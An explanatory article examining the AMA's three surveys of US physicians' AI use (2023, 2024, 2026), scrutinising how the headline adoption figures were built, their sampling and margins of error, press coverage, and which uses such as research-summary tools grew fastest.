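# Growth in physician AI use across the AMA's 2023, 2024 and 2026 surveys

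## The three surveys and who answered them

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of physicians in the United States, has asked US physicians three times since 2023 whether they use artificial intelligence (AI) in their work. Its headline figures for AI use are 38% in August 2023, 66% in November 2024 and 81% in early 2026. The last two figures include physicians who said they did not know which AI tools their practice offered. The 2023 questionnaire did not include that answer, so the 38% includes only physicians who picked at least one AI application from a list.

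### The AMA and its interest in the subject

The AMA is a professional association and a lobby. Its membership passed 300,000 in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. It presses Congress for higher Medicare payments and fights state bills that would let pharmacists, physician assistants and others do more of the work physicians now do. Dues brought in only $33 million of its $536.4 million revenue in 2025. Much more comes from coding products, which centre on CPT, the codes American physicians use to describe their services when they bill. The unit that sells these products earned $267.5 million after direct costs. AI services need codes too, and the AMA's web page on its AI work, *Augmented intelligence in medicine*, lists a CPT taxonomy for them among its resources.

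"Augmented intelligence" is the AMA's term for artificial intelligence, and it shortens both to AI. Its policymaking body, the House of Delegates, adopted a policy under that name in 2018. Medical Xpress' *AMA adopts policy on augmented intelligence* (2018) gave the reasoning that the tools should enhance the decisions of physicians and patients. The term expresses the view that AI should assist physicians, not replace them, but it does not narrow the technology that the surveys cover. The AMA's first report treats the two terms as synonyms, and its questions to physicians use the phrase "tools using AI".

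In October 2025 the AMA opened a Center for Digital Health and AI, and the 2026 survey appeared under its name. The Center works on regulation, fitting AI tools into clinical routine, training, and partnerships with technology companies and government. In Fierce Healthcare's *AMA launches initiative in bid for AI policy leadership*, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said its chance to lead was narrowing and that "we need to get in this now."

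A high adoption figure helps an association with these plans, because it can more easily demand a say over a technology that most of its profession already uses. At the Center's launch, the AMA said that roughly two-thirds of physicians had brought AI tools into their practice in some form, and its annual report repeats the claim as "2 out of 3 physicians". Both statements match the 66% from November 2024, which includes physicians who did not know what their practice offered. Figures on worry also help the AMA, since it campaigns for safeguards and for limits on physicians' liability. These interests are a reason to check the counts behind the headline figures, though they do not push every result in the same direction.

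### From a digital health study to three AI surveys

The AI surveys grew out of an older series on digital health, which the AMA ran in 2016, 2019 and 2022. For the last of these, the AMA (2022) used a panel of physicians from WebMD, a health information company, and set quotas to keep the mix of physicians close to that of 2016. The 1,300 participants were split evenly between primary care physicians and specialists. They had to be between 28 and 65 years old, own or be employed by a practice, and spend at least 20 hours a week on direct patient care.

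In that study, 18% of physicians said they already used augmented intelligence to make their practice more efficient, and 16% said they used it for clinical purposes. The AMA described this in its press release as nearly one in five. Some physicians may have reported both uses, so the share using AI for either purpose could be anywhere from 18% to 34%.

The AMA based its 2023 questionnaire on the 2022 one and reused one question almost word for word: "Which, if any, of these do you currently incorporate into your practice?" In 2022, that question covered seven digital tools, such as video visits and remote monitoring. The 2022 questionnaire asked about AI in a separate item on when physicians expected to start using various new technologies, with "already using" as one of the answers. The 18% figure for 2022 and the 38% figure for 2023 therefore come from different questions and different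 kinds of sample, so the difference between them does not measure a year's growth.

The AI survey proper has had three rounds, or waves:

| Wave | In the field | Report dated | Respondents | Sampling source and platform | Responses counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | August 2023 | November 2023 | 1,081 | AMA Physician Professional Data; Qualtrics | Full completes |
| 2024 | November 2024 | February 2025 | 1,183 | AMA Physician Professional Data; Qualtrics | Full completes |
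| 2026 | 15 January to 2 February 2026 | March 2026 | 1,692, of whom 1,342 answered the question on adoption | Not stated | Full completes and qualified partial responses |

The AMA's 2026 press release described the survey as annual since 2023, but the AMA did not conduct one in 2025. The first two surveys were 15 months apart and the last two about 14 months apart, so a yearly growth rate from first to last should be based on a span of about 29 months.

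The AMA published the three reports one after another at the same web address, so a link in an older article may open a newer report. It is worth checking the date on the title page before using a number from any copy.

For the first wave, the AMA (2023) drew its sample from Physician Professional Data, its database of American physicians, and ran the questionnaire on Qualtrics, a commercial survey platform. The February 2025 report on the second wave names the same source and platform, but the 2026 report names neither.

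The database, formerly the Physician Masterfile, comes close to a census of the profession. The AMA began collecting the records in 1906. The database covers both members and non-members, with details of their education, licences and specialties taken from medical schools, accrediting bodies and government agencies. NYU Data Catalog's *AMA Physician Masterfile* puts its size at more than 1.4 million physicians, residents and medical students. It is a better starting point for a survey than a membership list, which would miss most physicians. It is also better in one respect than the 2022 WebMD panel, which consisted of people who had agreed to take part in research. The AMA does not give the number of physicians it invited, so outsiders cannot calculate the response rate.

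### Full answers, partial answers and the make-up of the sample

In 2023 and 2024 the AMA counted only physicians who finished the questionnaire. In 2026 it also counted "qualified partial responses", from physicians who left some questions blank but answered enough for analysis. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) describes this change in its methodology pages but does not give the threshold for "enough" or the number of respondents who finished.

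Each percentage from 2026 is based only on the physicians who answered that question. There were 1,692 for the question on whether AI gives an advantage in caring for patients, 1,342 for the one on adoption and 1,163 for the one on loss of skills. The adoption figure therefore leaves out 350 physicians, about a fifth of the respondents. Of the 1,342 who did answer, 72% named at least one AI application that they use. The share among all 1,692 would be 57% if none of the missing 350 used AI and 78% if all of them did. Even the lower figure is above the 48% who named an application in 2024.

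The new rule also makes the surveys harder to compare, because the first two included only physicians who finished the questionnaire. Finishing a long questionnaire about AI probably takes some interest in AI. If physicians who stopped partway use AI less, including them lowered the 2026 figure, and the rise since 2024 was slightly larger than reported. Separate 2026 results for physicians who finished would settle this, but the AMA's report doesn't include them.

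TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* reports that 2,051 physicians were polled for the 2026 survey, but the AMA's report gives a total of 1,692 and does not include the higher figure. The article doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps 2,051 physicians began the questionnaire and the AMA then removed those who were ineligible or had answered too little, but this is a guess.

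The 2026 respondents were mostly experienced clinicians. At the median they had spent 20 years in practice after residency, gave 35 hours a week to direct patient care and worked in a practice of 26 physicians. The AMA's breakdown of the sample runs as follows:

| Characteristic | Share of 2026 respondents |
|---|---|
| Practice setting | Group practice 38%, hospital 24%, solo practice 11%, medical school 9%, other or not specified 17% |
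| Specialty | Primary care 25%, hospital-based specialties 20%, medical specialties 15%, surgical specialties 13%, paediatrics 10%, psychiatry and behavioural health 8%, obstetrics and gynaecology 6%, other or not specified 3% |
| Region | South 35%, Midwest 22%, Northeast 22%, West 21% |
| Ownership | 23% own all or part of their practice |

For 2023 the AMA published a less detailed profile: 420 primary care physicians and 661 specialists, or 305 practice owners and 776 employed physicians. Owners made up 28% of the 2023 sample and 23% of the 2026 sample. Primary care fell from 39% to 25%, but much of that drop may come from different categories, since the 2026 profile lists paediatrics separately and the 2023 primary care group may well have included it. If these groups differ in their use of AI, a change in the mix would change the adoption figure even if no physician's own use changed.

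Survey researchers usually correct for an unrepresentative sample by weighting the answers. If a quarter of all physicians are under 40 but only an eighth of the respondents are, each young respondent counts double and each older one counts for slightly less than one. The Association of American Medical Colleges weighted a survey of 6,000 physicians that closed in March 2019 by specialty group, gender, age group and whether a physician had trained abroad. It took the true proportions from the AMA's Masterfile. For a different AMA survey, on the costs of running a practice, Mathematica's *Physician Practice Information Survey Methodology Report* (2023) includes a section on weighting and adjustments for non-response. So the AMA has the data that weighting requires and has commissioned this kind of work for another survey. Its three AI reports do not mention weighting or give a response rate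 or margin of error.

### Sampling error, and the error that a formula cannot catch

Readers can work out the missing margin of error for themselves. It is the range around a survey percentage that allows for the luck of the draw, here at the customary 95% confidence: if the AMA drew many random samples of the same size, about 95 in 100 would give a percentage within that distance of the true one. The formula is

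1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the percentage written as a fraction and n is the base. The square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the truth, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors that takes in 95% of samples.

For 2023, p is 0.38 and n is 1,081, so √(p(1 − p)/n) is 0.0148. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about ±2.9 percentage points. The same calculation gives about ±2.4 points for the 72% of 1,342 physicians who named an application in 2026. As a check, the formula also reproduces the AAMC's published margin of ±1.3 points, using 6,000 respondents and p at 0.5, where the margin is widest.

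A change between two surveys carries the sampling error of both, so its margin of error is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. That is about 4 points for 2023 to 2024 and slightly less for 2024 to 2026. The share of physicians naming at least one application rose by 10 points over the first interval and 24 over the second, so sampling error is a poor explanation for either increase.

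Participation was voluntary, so the respondents were not quite the random sample of physicians that these calculations assume. Physicians who already use AI, or who like talking about it, may be more willing to answer a survey about it than colleagues who are not interested in it. The margin of error formula doesn't account for this self-selection bias because it uses only p and n, with no information about the people who declined. A larger sample reduces the margin of error but doesn't reduce the bias.

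If, hypothetically, physicians who use AI were 1.5 times as likely to respond in 2026 as those who do not, a survey result of 72% would correspond to a true share of about 63%. That 9-point error would be nearly four times the margin the formula gives.

The published data make it hard to tell whether anything like this happened. One hint comes from the 2023 survey, which asked physicians to compare themselves with others in their specialty. Some 49% said they were ahead of most of their peers in taking up new technology, and only 14% called themselves sceptical or among the last to adopt. If physicians rated themselves accurately, a representative sample would not lean so far towards early adoption. Some of the lean is probably self-flattery, though, because the 2022 panel had a similar one. The AMA classed 576 of those 1,300 physicians as eager about technology and 162 as sceptical. But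 that study was also about digital tools, so it may have attracted the same sort of person.

This problem affects the growth in the figures less than their level. If AI users had been one and a half times as likely as non-users to respond in both 2023 and 2026, the true 2023 share would have been about 29% instead of 38%, and the rise to 63% in 2026 would still be 34 points, the same as in the published figures. The bias would distort the trend only if it changed between surveys. If AI users had been no more likely to respond in 2023 but one and a half times as likely in 2026, the true rise would have been from 38% to 63%, or 25 points.

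## How the adoption figure is built

The AMA takes all its adoption figures from one question, in which physicians select from a list the AI use cases they "currently incorporate into" their practice. A use case is a named application of AI, such as drafting visit notes or translating for a patient. The list had 15 use cases in 2023 and 2024 and 17 in 2026, and physicians could select as many as applied. Those who used none could choose "None of the above". Since 2024, physicians who don't know which AI use cases their practice offers have had a separate answer to choose.

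### From the answers to the headline

The AMA sorts respondents into three groups. Those who ticked at least one use case count as "explicit AI use", those who ticked "None of the above" count as no reported use, and the rest gave the uncertain response. A physician who occasionally uses AI to translate a discharge sheet therefore counts the same as one who relies on it every day for notes, chart summaries and diagnosis.

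| Share of physicians answering the question | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use (at least one named use case) | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Uncertain response | no such answer | 18% | 9% |
| No reported use ("None of the above") | 62% | 34% | 19% |
| Headline figure (explicit use plus uncertain responses) | 38% | 66% | 81% |

The headline figure is the sum of explicit use and uncertain responses, which is 48% + 18% = 66% for 2024 and 72% + 9% = 81% for 2026. This is the share of physicians who did not choose "None of the above". For 2023 there were no uncertain responses to add, so the headline figure and explicit use are both 38%.

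The AMA calls the sum "any awareness or use". "Awareness" is a generous term for the uncertain response, because a physician who gives it may know that the practice has AI tools but be unable to name them, or may not know whether it has any. The published data don't separate the two. The AMA writes in its methodology pages that it reports these responses separately, as a measure of awareness and visibility. The chart does this, but the 81% beside it includes them.

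It is also not entirely clear whose use the question covers. "Your practice" can mean a physician's own work or the organisation where the physician works, and in 2026 the AMA told respondents to answer for their primary practice environment. One of the listed use cases is a chatbot that handles customer service for patients. A surgeon whose hospital runs one on its website might tick it because the hospital uses it, or leave it blank because she doesn't use it herself. In its chart, the AMA labels the no-use group "No use cases present in practice", which fits a question about the organisation. In its methodology, however, it describes the same answers as physicians' own reports of the tools they incorporate, and says the survey did not verify what organisations had deployed.

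The AMA did not ask how often physicians used a tool at work. The 2026 survey asked about frequency only for personal use outside work, such as AI-assisted internet searches and chatbots.

The list of use cases can also miss some AI use. In 2023 the AMA asked separately about ChatGPT, Bard and similar products, and 22% of physicians said they used one in their professional life, often or occasionally. Someone who used ChatGPT only to prepare a lecture would have found no matching use case and could reasonably have chosen "None of the above". The AMA has not published how many of the 22% also ticked a use case, so the share using AI in any form could be anywhere from 38%, if all of them did, to 60%, if none did.

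### What the AMA called the figure

In February 2025, the AMA reported that 66% of physicians in its 2024 survey currently used at least one of the 15 AI use cases. That is the definition of explicit use, which the AMA's later breakdown puts at 48% for 2024. The February 2025 report also put non-users at 33%, down from 62%. Users and non-users together made up 99% of respondents, so the AMA had evidently counted the 18% who were unsure as users.

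Its announcements did the same. The press release was the AMA's *Physician enthusiasm grows for health care AI*, and a news article followed two weeks or so later by Henry (2025), in *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*. In March 2026 the AMA changed the label on the results page of its report but kept the word "use" in the report's summary, in the press release, the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, and in a news article, the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. The wordings compare as follows:

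| Published | Where | Figure | What the AMA wrote about physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AMA report | 38% | "currently using AI in practice" |
| February 2025 | AMA report | 66% | currently use at least one of the 15 use cases |
| February 2025 | AMA press release | 66% | "currently use AI in their practice" |
| February 2025 | Henry, news article | 66% | "reported using health care AI" |
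| March 2026 | AMA report, results page | 81% | "any awareness or use of AI" |
| March 2026 | AMA report, summary | over 80% | "currently use AI in a professional context" |
| March 2026 | AMA press release | 81% | "use AI in their practices" |
| March 2026 | AMA news article | over 80% | "use AI professionally" |

The AMA's press release on the 2023 survey, *Physicians enthusiastic but cautious about health care AI*, reported that 38% of physicians used AI tools. Robeznieks, in *Big majority of doctors see upsides to using health care AI*, wrote that "only 38%" were using AI at the time. The word "use" was accurate for 2023 because all of the 38% had named something they used. In 2025 and again in 2026, the AMA applied the same word to a figure calculated differently.

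The relabelling came late. On 7 January 2026, eight days before the third survey opened, Healthcare Purchasing News' *AMA Shares Results of Survey Regarding Physician Use of AI* (2026) still repeated the AMA's statement that adoption rates had "soared from 38% to 66% over the last year". The two surveys behind those figures were 15 months apart, and the later one was by then more than a year old.

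Henry called the rise from 38% to 66% a 78% jump, but the rounded figures give 74% (66 ÷ 38 = 1.74). Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because the largest increase consistent with those figures, from about 37.5% to 66.5%, is only 77%. A starting figure of 37% would give 78%, so an error in the 2023 number is one possible explanation. The article and the press release also sometimes describe the group as three in five physicians, although 66% is closer to two in three.

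### Counting the unsure physicians as users

The headline figure is a count of users only if every physician who gave the uncertain response was using AI. Some probably were, because hospitals buy AI as a feature of larger systems, especially electronic health records, and a physician may read a chart summary without knowing that AI wrote it.

In its press release on the 2024 survey, the AMA wrote that 66% of physicians "indicated they currently use AI in their practice". The breakdown that the AMA published in 2026 shows that only 48% had named a use case. The other 18% had said they did not know which use cases their practice offered. More than a quarter of the physicians counted as AI users in 2024 (18 of 66 percentage points) had therefore not reported any use of their own, compared with one in nine (9 of 81) in 2026.

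Explicit use can serve as a lower estimate of how many physicians used one of the listed tools, and the headline figure as an upper estimate. The range is 48% to 66% for 2024 and 72% to 81% for 2026. It narrowed from 18 points to 9 because fewer physicians were unsure, so the choice of figure matters less for 2026. Neither end is a strict limit, since some physicians who chose "None of the above" may also have used AI without knowing it.

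### How the press read the results

Most outlets reported the larger figure, 81%, as the share of physicians who use AI. Fierce Healthcare reported that 81% currently use it in a professional context. The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption* said 81% used AI in their practices, up from 38%. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* gave the figure as "more than 81%", and Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2026) rounded it down to 80%. These outlets were repeating the AMA's press release, which gives the 81% and 38% figures but not the 72%, which appears only in the report itself.

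Other accounts made claims that the survey question can't support. *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, opens with more than four in five physicians "regularly using" AI, although the survey did not ask how regularly they used it at work. The article later switches to the AMA's "awareness or use" and compares that 81% with the 38% from 2023, which did not include awareness. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Use Among Physicians Has Doubled, AMA Survey Finds* says over 80% of physicians use AI for documentation and other administrative tasks. But the list of use cases includes clinical ones such as assistive diagnosis, and the total includes physicians who were unsure.

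TechTarget counted only explicit use in all three surveys, reporting a rise from 38% to 48% to 72%. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* (2026) correctly described the 72% as physicians with at least one known use case, but described the 81% as physicians who report that their healthcare organisation uses AI in some capacity. That is an understandable reading of "awareness", but the 81% includes physicians who do not know what their practice offers, and they have not reported that it uses AI.

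Coverage of the previous survey was more uniform. Chief Healthcare Executive (2025) reported that two out of three doctors were using AI, and the AMA's own release gave no lower figure.

### When growth was fastest

The choice of figure changes the history of adoption as well as its current level. The monthly rates below allow for the 15 months between the first two surveys and the 14 or so between the last two:

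| Measure | August 2023 to November 2024 | November 2024 to early 2026 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | +28 points (1.9 a month) | +15 points (1.1 a month) | +43 points (1.5 a month) |
| Explicit use | +10 points (0.7 a month) | +24 points (1.7 a month) | +34 points (1.2 a month) |

The headline figure grew rapidly during 2024 and more slowly afterwards, while explicit use grew modestly at first and much faster in 2025. Someone looking for the cause of the growth, such as a new product, a price cut or a change in hospital purchasing, would therefore search in a different year depending on which series they trusted.

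The contradiction comes from the uncertain response. Of the 28 points that the headline figure gained from 2023 to 2024, 10 came from more physicians naming a use case and 18 came from adding the uncertain response. From 2024 to 2026, explicit use rose by 24 points but the uncertain share fell by 9, so the headline rose by only 15. A physician who was unsure in 2024 and could name a tool in 2026 would add to explicit use but not to the headline, which already included uncertain responses.

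The 2023 headline would have been higher if that year's questionnaire had offered the same answers as the 2024 one and some physicians who chose "None of the above" had instead said they were unsure. If 18% of physicians had said so, as in 2024, the 2023 headline would have been 56%, and the series would run 56%, 66%, 81%. Growth would then have been faster in the second interval, at 15 points compared with 10 in the first, as it was for explicit use. The two growth rates would be equal if about 12% had been unsure in 2023, and with any higher share the apparent slowdown disappears.

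The share of physicians who were unsure in 2023 was probably above 12%. The share halved between 2024 and 2026 as AI became more familiar, and it is unlikely to have been lower in 2023 than in 2024, since the tools were newer. For each of the 15 use cases in the 2023 survey, at least half the respondents said they were not very familiar or not at all familiar, ranging from 50% for assistive diagnosis to 77% for predicting patient demand and staffing needs.

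The acceleration in explicit use is also large when measured by the share of physicians who named no use case. That share fell by about a sixth between 2023 and November 2024, from 62% to 52%, and by nearly half over the next 14 months, to 28%.

The AMA's claim that use has more than doubled since 2023 also depends on which 2026 figure is used. The headline figure of 81% is 2.1 times the 2023 figure of 38%, while explicit use, at 72%, is 1.9 times the 2023 figure. Sampling error alone allows the ratio for explicit use to be anywhere from about 1.7 to 2.1, so "roughly doubled" is a fair description. The reported percentages more than double only if the 2026 figure includes the 9% who were unsure and the 2023 figure includes no unsure physicians.

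### Changes that affect explicit use

Explicit use has the same definition in all three waves, but other parts of the questionnaire changed. The AMA acknowledges in its methodology that these updates "limit strict comparability across all survey waves". The press release compares 81% with 38% without this caveat.

Because the 2023 survey lacked the answer added in 2024, its 38% figure for explicit use may be too high. A physician who suspected that the hospital's software used AI had no way to say so in 2023, and might have guessed by ticking the most likely use case. In 2024, the same physician could have chosen the new answer. Such guesses would also make the measured rise from 2023 to 2024 too small. If 6 of the 38 percentage points were guesses, for example, the comparable 2023 figure would be 32%, and the rise to 48% would be 16 points instead of 10.

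Guessing could cancel the acceleration only if the true rise in the first interval were about 26 points, which would match the monthly rate of the second. The true 2023 figure would then be about 22%, and guesses would account for the other 16 of the 38 points. More than two in five of the physicians who ticked something would have been guessing, which is hard to believe when they could have chosen "None of the above". Most unsure physicians probably did choose it, in which case the 38% is accurate and only the 62% is inflated.

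The two use cases that the AMA added in 2026, a clinical chatbot for patients and virtual patient simulation for training, have the opposite effect, because a longer list gives physicians more chances to select an item. But the additions raise explicit use only through physicians who use at least one of them and none of the 15 older items. Almost 15% of all physicians would have to fit that description for the additions to account for all of the faster growth in the second interval. So many physicians are unlikely to use a training simulator or a patient chatbot while having no AI help with notes, summaries, translation, messages or diagnosis. The AMA could check this with very little work by recalculating the 2026 figure on the old list, but it has not published such a figure.

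The AMA also began counting partly completed questionnaires in 2026. The comparison of full and partial answers showed that this more likely lowered the 2026 figure than raised it.

Physicians' improving recognition of AI tools is harder to deal with. The AMA writes that differences between the waves may reflect both changes in adoption and physicians getting better at recognising AI-enabled tools. Suppose a records system was already drafting summaries with AI in 2024, but its users learned this only in 2025. They would have given the uncertain response or "None of the above" in the 2024 survey, then ticked a use case in the 2026 survey. Explicit use would rise even though they were working the same way as before.

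The uncertain responses help to limit how much of the rise this could explain. In the most sceptical case, the 18% of physicians who were unsure in 2024 were all already using one of the listed tools, and none of the 9% who were unsure in 2026 were. Use would then have grown from 66% to 72%. That 6-point rise is still more than the margin of error of just under 4 points for a change between these two surveys. In the opposite case, where none of the unsure physicians were users in 2024 and all of them were in 2026, use would have grown from 48% to 81%, or 33 points. Both cases are extreme. If the same proportion of unsure physicians were users in both years, use would have grown by between 15 points (if all were users) and 24 points (if none were).

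This calculation does not cover physicians who confidently chose "None of the above" in 2024 and were wrong. Their number is unknown, and repeating the survey with the same people would not identify them. That would require records of which tools each practice had installed and who had opened them. The fall in the no-use group, from 34% to 19%, may therefore include some physicians who discovered that they had already been using AI.

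### What each figure can support

The headline figure is useful for tracking the share of physicians who report no AI at all, which fell from about a third in 2024 to about a fifth in 2026. The 66% and 81% are comparable, apart from the longer list and the partial responses, because the AMA has offered the same three kinds of answer since 2024. The change matters to a hospital or regulator concerned with exposure to AI, because physicians who don't know which tools their practice offers may still be acting on the tools' output. Leaving out the unsure would understate that exposure, and the 9% who could not say which AI tools their practice offered deserve attention in their own right. It is misleading to call the headline figure "use" or to compare it with the 38% from 2023.

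Explicit use is the better basis for describing what physicians do. It counts only physicians who identify a particular application, and it means nearly the same thing in each wave. It may miss physicians who use AI unknowingly and include some who guessed, but neither error depends on an answer option added midway through the series. On this measure, 72% of the physicians who answered used AI in early 2026, up from 38% in August 2023, and most of the increase came after November 2024.

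## Which uses grew, and whether each user does more

Between 2023 and 2026, use grew for all seven AI applications that the AMA reported in every survey, but by very different amounts. Summarizing medical research rose from the tenth most common use to the most common. Translation and help with diagnosis, which were among the four most common uses in 2023, grew least.

The 2023 figures below come from the AMA's *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in heath care* (2023), and the later figures come from the AMA's 2026 report, which gives results for only seven of the 17 use cases. The percentages are of all physicians who answered the question, including those who don't use AI.

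| Use case | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 | Change, 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% | +33 points |
| Discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% | +16 points |
| Documentation of billing codes, charts and visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% | +15 points |
| Chart summaries | 8% | 12% | 28% | +20 points |
| Draft replies to patient portal messages | 5% | 9% | 19% | +14 points |
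| Translation | 11% | 14% | 18% | +7 points |
| Assistive diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% | +6 points |

### What the tools do in a working day

Physicians use research-summary tools much as they would a search engine. A doctor who is unsure which antibiotic suits a patient with kidney disease types in the question and gets a short answer with references to journal articles. The best-known product is OpenEvidence. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) describe it as a search aid that accepts questions in ordinary language, including details of a patient's case. UpToDate, an older reference service, offers articles by experts on each clinical topic, and the physician has to find and read the right one.

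Documentation tools write the record of a visit. Many are AI scribes, also called ambient tools, which record the conversation between physician and patient, transcribe it and draft a note for the physician to correct and sign. Some also suggest billing codes. Other tools draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Chart summaries condense years of notes and test results into something a physician can read in a minute or two before a visit.

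AI can also draft replies to the messages patients send their physicians through portals, the secure websites and apps of medical practices. Margaret Lozovatsky, who leads digital health innovation at the AMA, said in the AMA interview *Artificial intelligence survey* that some of these drafts had worked less well than expected because physicians spent so much time editing them, but that some other clinicians loved them. She also said that a significant subset of clinicians did not find ambient tools helpful.

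Translation tools put written instructions or spoken conversation into the patient's language. Assistive diagnosis includes software that marks suspicious areas on a scan and chatbots that suggest possible causes of symptoms. CNN reported in August 2026 that many medical students and trainees, and some fully trained doctors, use chatbots to list possible diagnoses.

The categories overlap. A physician whose AI scribe writes both visit notes and progress notes could tick two boxes for one product, and one who asks a chatbot about a puzzling case could tick research summaries, diagnosis or both. The figures count tasks, so they can't be used to work out how many physicians have an AI scribe.

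### Where the new users are

Explicit use, the share of physicians who ticked at least one use case, rose by 34 points between 2023 and 2026. Research summaries rose by 33. Every physician who ticked research summaries is an explicit user, so subtracting one figure from the other gives the share who use AI only for other things:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | 38% | 48% | 72% |
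| Use AI for research summaries | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| Use AI, but not for research summaries | 32% | 35% | 33% |

The last row has hardly changed. Nearly all the net growth in AI use since 2023 is in the group of physicians who use it to look up medical evidence, though they may also use it for other tasks. No other tool shows this pattern. For documentation, for example, the same subtraction gives 25% in 2023, 27% in 2024 and 44% in 2026.

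This does not prove that research tools brought all these physicians to AI. Some who already had a scribe in 2024 probably added a research tool later, and others may have started with a scribe after that and then added a research tool. The AMA could clarify this by publishing how many physicians use only research summaries.

The timing of the growth also differs between tools. Use for documentation grew steadily, by 8 points between the first two surveys and 7 between the last two. Use for research summaries rose by 7 points and then by 26, and for chart summaries by 4 and then by 16. Documentation, the task physicians rated most relevant in 2023, therefore contributed little to the faster growth in explicit use after November 2024.

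Use of assistive diagnosis rose by one percentage point between 2023 and 2024, well within sampling error, and by 5 points between 2024 and 2026. Diagnosis and translation both grew more slowly than the number of AI users, so their shares among explicit users fell from 29% each in 2023 to 24% for diagnosis and 25% for translation in 2026. Over the same period, the share who ticked research summaries rose from 16% to 54%.

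In its 2026 chart, the AMA labels the growth in AI use for research summaries since 2023 as "+33%". This is an increase of 33 percentage points, as the AMA's news article correctly states. Use rose from 6% to 39%, which is a 550% increase.

### Why research summaries rose fastest

Physicians were interested in these tools well before they used them. In 2023, 61% said research summaries would be relevant to their practice and 40% were enthusiastic about them, but only 6% used them. Interest in documentation was higher, with 74% calling it relevant and 54% enthusiastic. Differences in interest therefore don't explain why research summaries overtook documentation.

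Ease of access is a better explanation. OpenEvidence came out in 2023 and is free for health professionals (Philip and Kurian, *OpenEvidence*, 2026). Physicians sign up with their federal provider ID number, and advertising by drug and device companies pays for the service, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). A physician can start using it between two appointments. A scribe or a tool that drafts portal replies usually has to work with the electronic health record, so the employer has to choose, buy and install it. Many physicians have little say in that. In the AMA's 2023 survey, 20% reported no influence over their practice's technology decisions, and another 32% said only that their opinion was considered.

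In a survey of hospitalists, physicians who care for patients in hospital, Bagla et al. (2026) found that two-thirds had taken up AI on their own, without institutional oversight, and that they preferred a platform made for medicine. Although adoption was wide, most used AI in fewer than a quarter of their patient encounters.

The timing of public interest in OpenEvidence also fits. Patel, Liu and Jena (2025), in *Public Interest in an AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Tool*, tracked Google searches and estimated website visits for OpenEvidence and UpToDate from January 2021 to June 2025. Using a statistical method that detects changes in a trend, they found that US searches for OpenEvidence grew by 2.8% a month until June 2024 and by 13.7% a month afterwards. The later rate multiplies searches by almost five in a year. The AMA ran its second survey five months after the change, so most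 of the growth came too late for the 2024 results.

By June 2025, OpenEvidence had about 1.59 million visits a month. Over the study period, monthly visits to UpToDate fell from 5.63 million to 2.67 million. The researchers found no change in searches for OpenEvidence in Canada, where it was not available, so a general rise in curiosity is unlikely to have caused the American trend. The search and visit data don't identify users, though, and some were presumably students or members of the public.

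Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study of OpenEvidence's own records on verified clinicians, published in *JAMA* in October 2026. It reports that monthly users grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) notes that 556,200 of the 952,008 clinicians in the study were physicians and that three of the study's authors came from OpenEvidence. Anupam Jena, the corresponding author, contrasted the speed of this growth with that of electronic health records, which spread slowly until the government regulated them.

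Growth continued after the AMA closed its third survey. In May 2026 physicians asked OpenEvidence 30 million questions, nearly twice as many as six months earlier, according to company figures in the New York Times article *Have a Thorny Medical Question* (2026). Other products must have contributed to the AMA's figure, since physicians can also ask ChatGPT and similar chatbots about research. The AMA did not ask which product they used.

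Trust in the sources seems to have helped. Ben Long, a doctor in Corinth, Mississippi, told The New York Times that he considers himself sceptical of AI but was reassured that OpenEvidence draws on peer-reviewed work. He began by asking it factual questions and now treats it as "a consultant, a thought partner".

His experience shows that the AMA's label "summaries of medical research" fits this use only loosely. According to Harvard, 51.9% of the questions in the *JAMA* study concerned clinical decisions, especially treatment, and another 13.9% concerned diagnosis. If physicians in the AMA survey had this kind of tool in mind, many of the 39% are consulting AI about the care of particular patients, not just using it to keep up with journals.

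In 2025 the AMA's journal group, the JAMA Network, made a commercial agreement that lets OpenEvidence use the full text of its journals in answers. The AMA's article on the 2026 survey mentions the agreement and repeats the company's estimate that 40% of US doctors use the tool daily. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which 39% of physicians reported using any AI tool for research summaries, at any frequency. The AMA doesn't explain how the company arrived at its figure. The survey may have missed many users, or the company may define daily use broadly.

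Surveys by Doximity, an online network for physicians, support at least the AMA's ranking of uses. Literature search was also the most common use in Doximity's January 2026 results, ahead of AI scribes.

### Uses per physician and uses per user

Physicians now use an average of 2.3 AI use cases, up from 1.1 in 2023, according to the AMA. Both averages include physicians who use no AI, so they rise whenever a non-user starts, even if nobody else changes anything. The increase therefore does not necessarily mean that each AI user does twice as much with it.

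The average number of use cases per physician in 2023 can be calculated from the published percentage who selected each one. Those percentages add up to 114 across the 15 use cases, so every 100 physicians selected 114 use cases in total, or 1.1 each. Only 38 of those 100 selected any, so users averaged 3.0 use cases each.

The AMA's 2026 average of 2.3 use cases must cover all respondents, not only users, although the AMA does not say so. If it covered only users, who are 72 of every 100 physicians, those 100 physicians would have selected about 166 use cases in total (2.3 × 72), but the seven published use cases alone add up to 179. Dividing 2.3 by 0.72 gives an average of 3.2 use cases per user.

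| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use cases per respondent | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Explicit use | 38% | 72% |
| Use cases per user | 3.0 | 3.2 |

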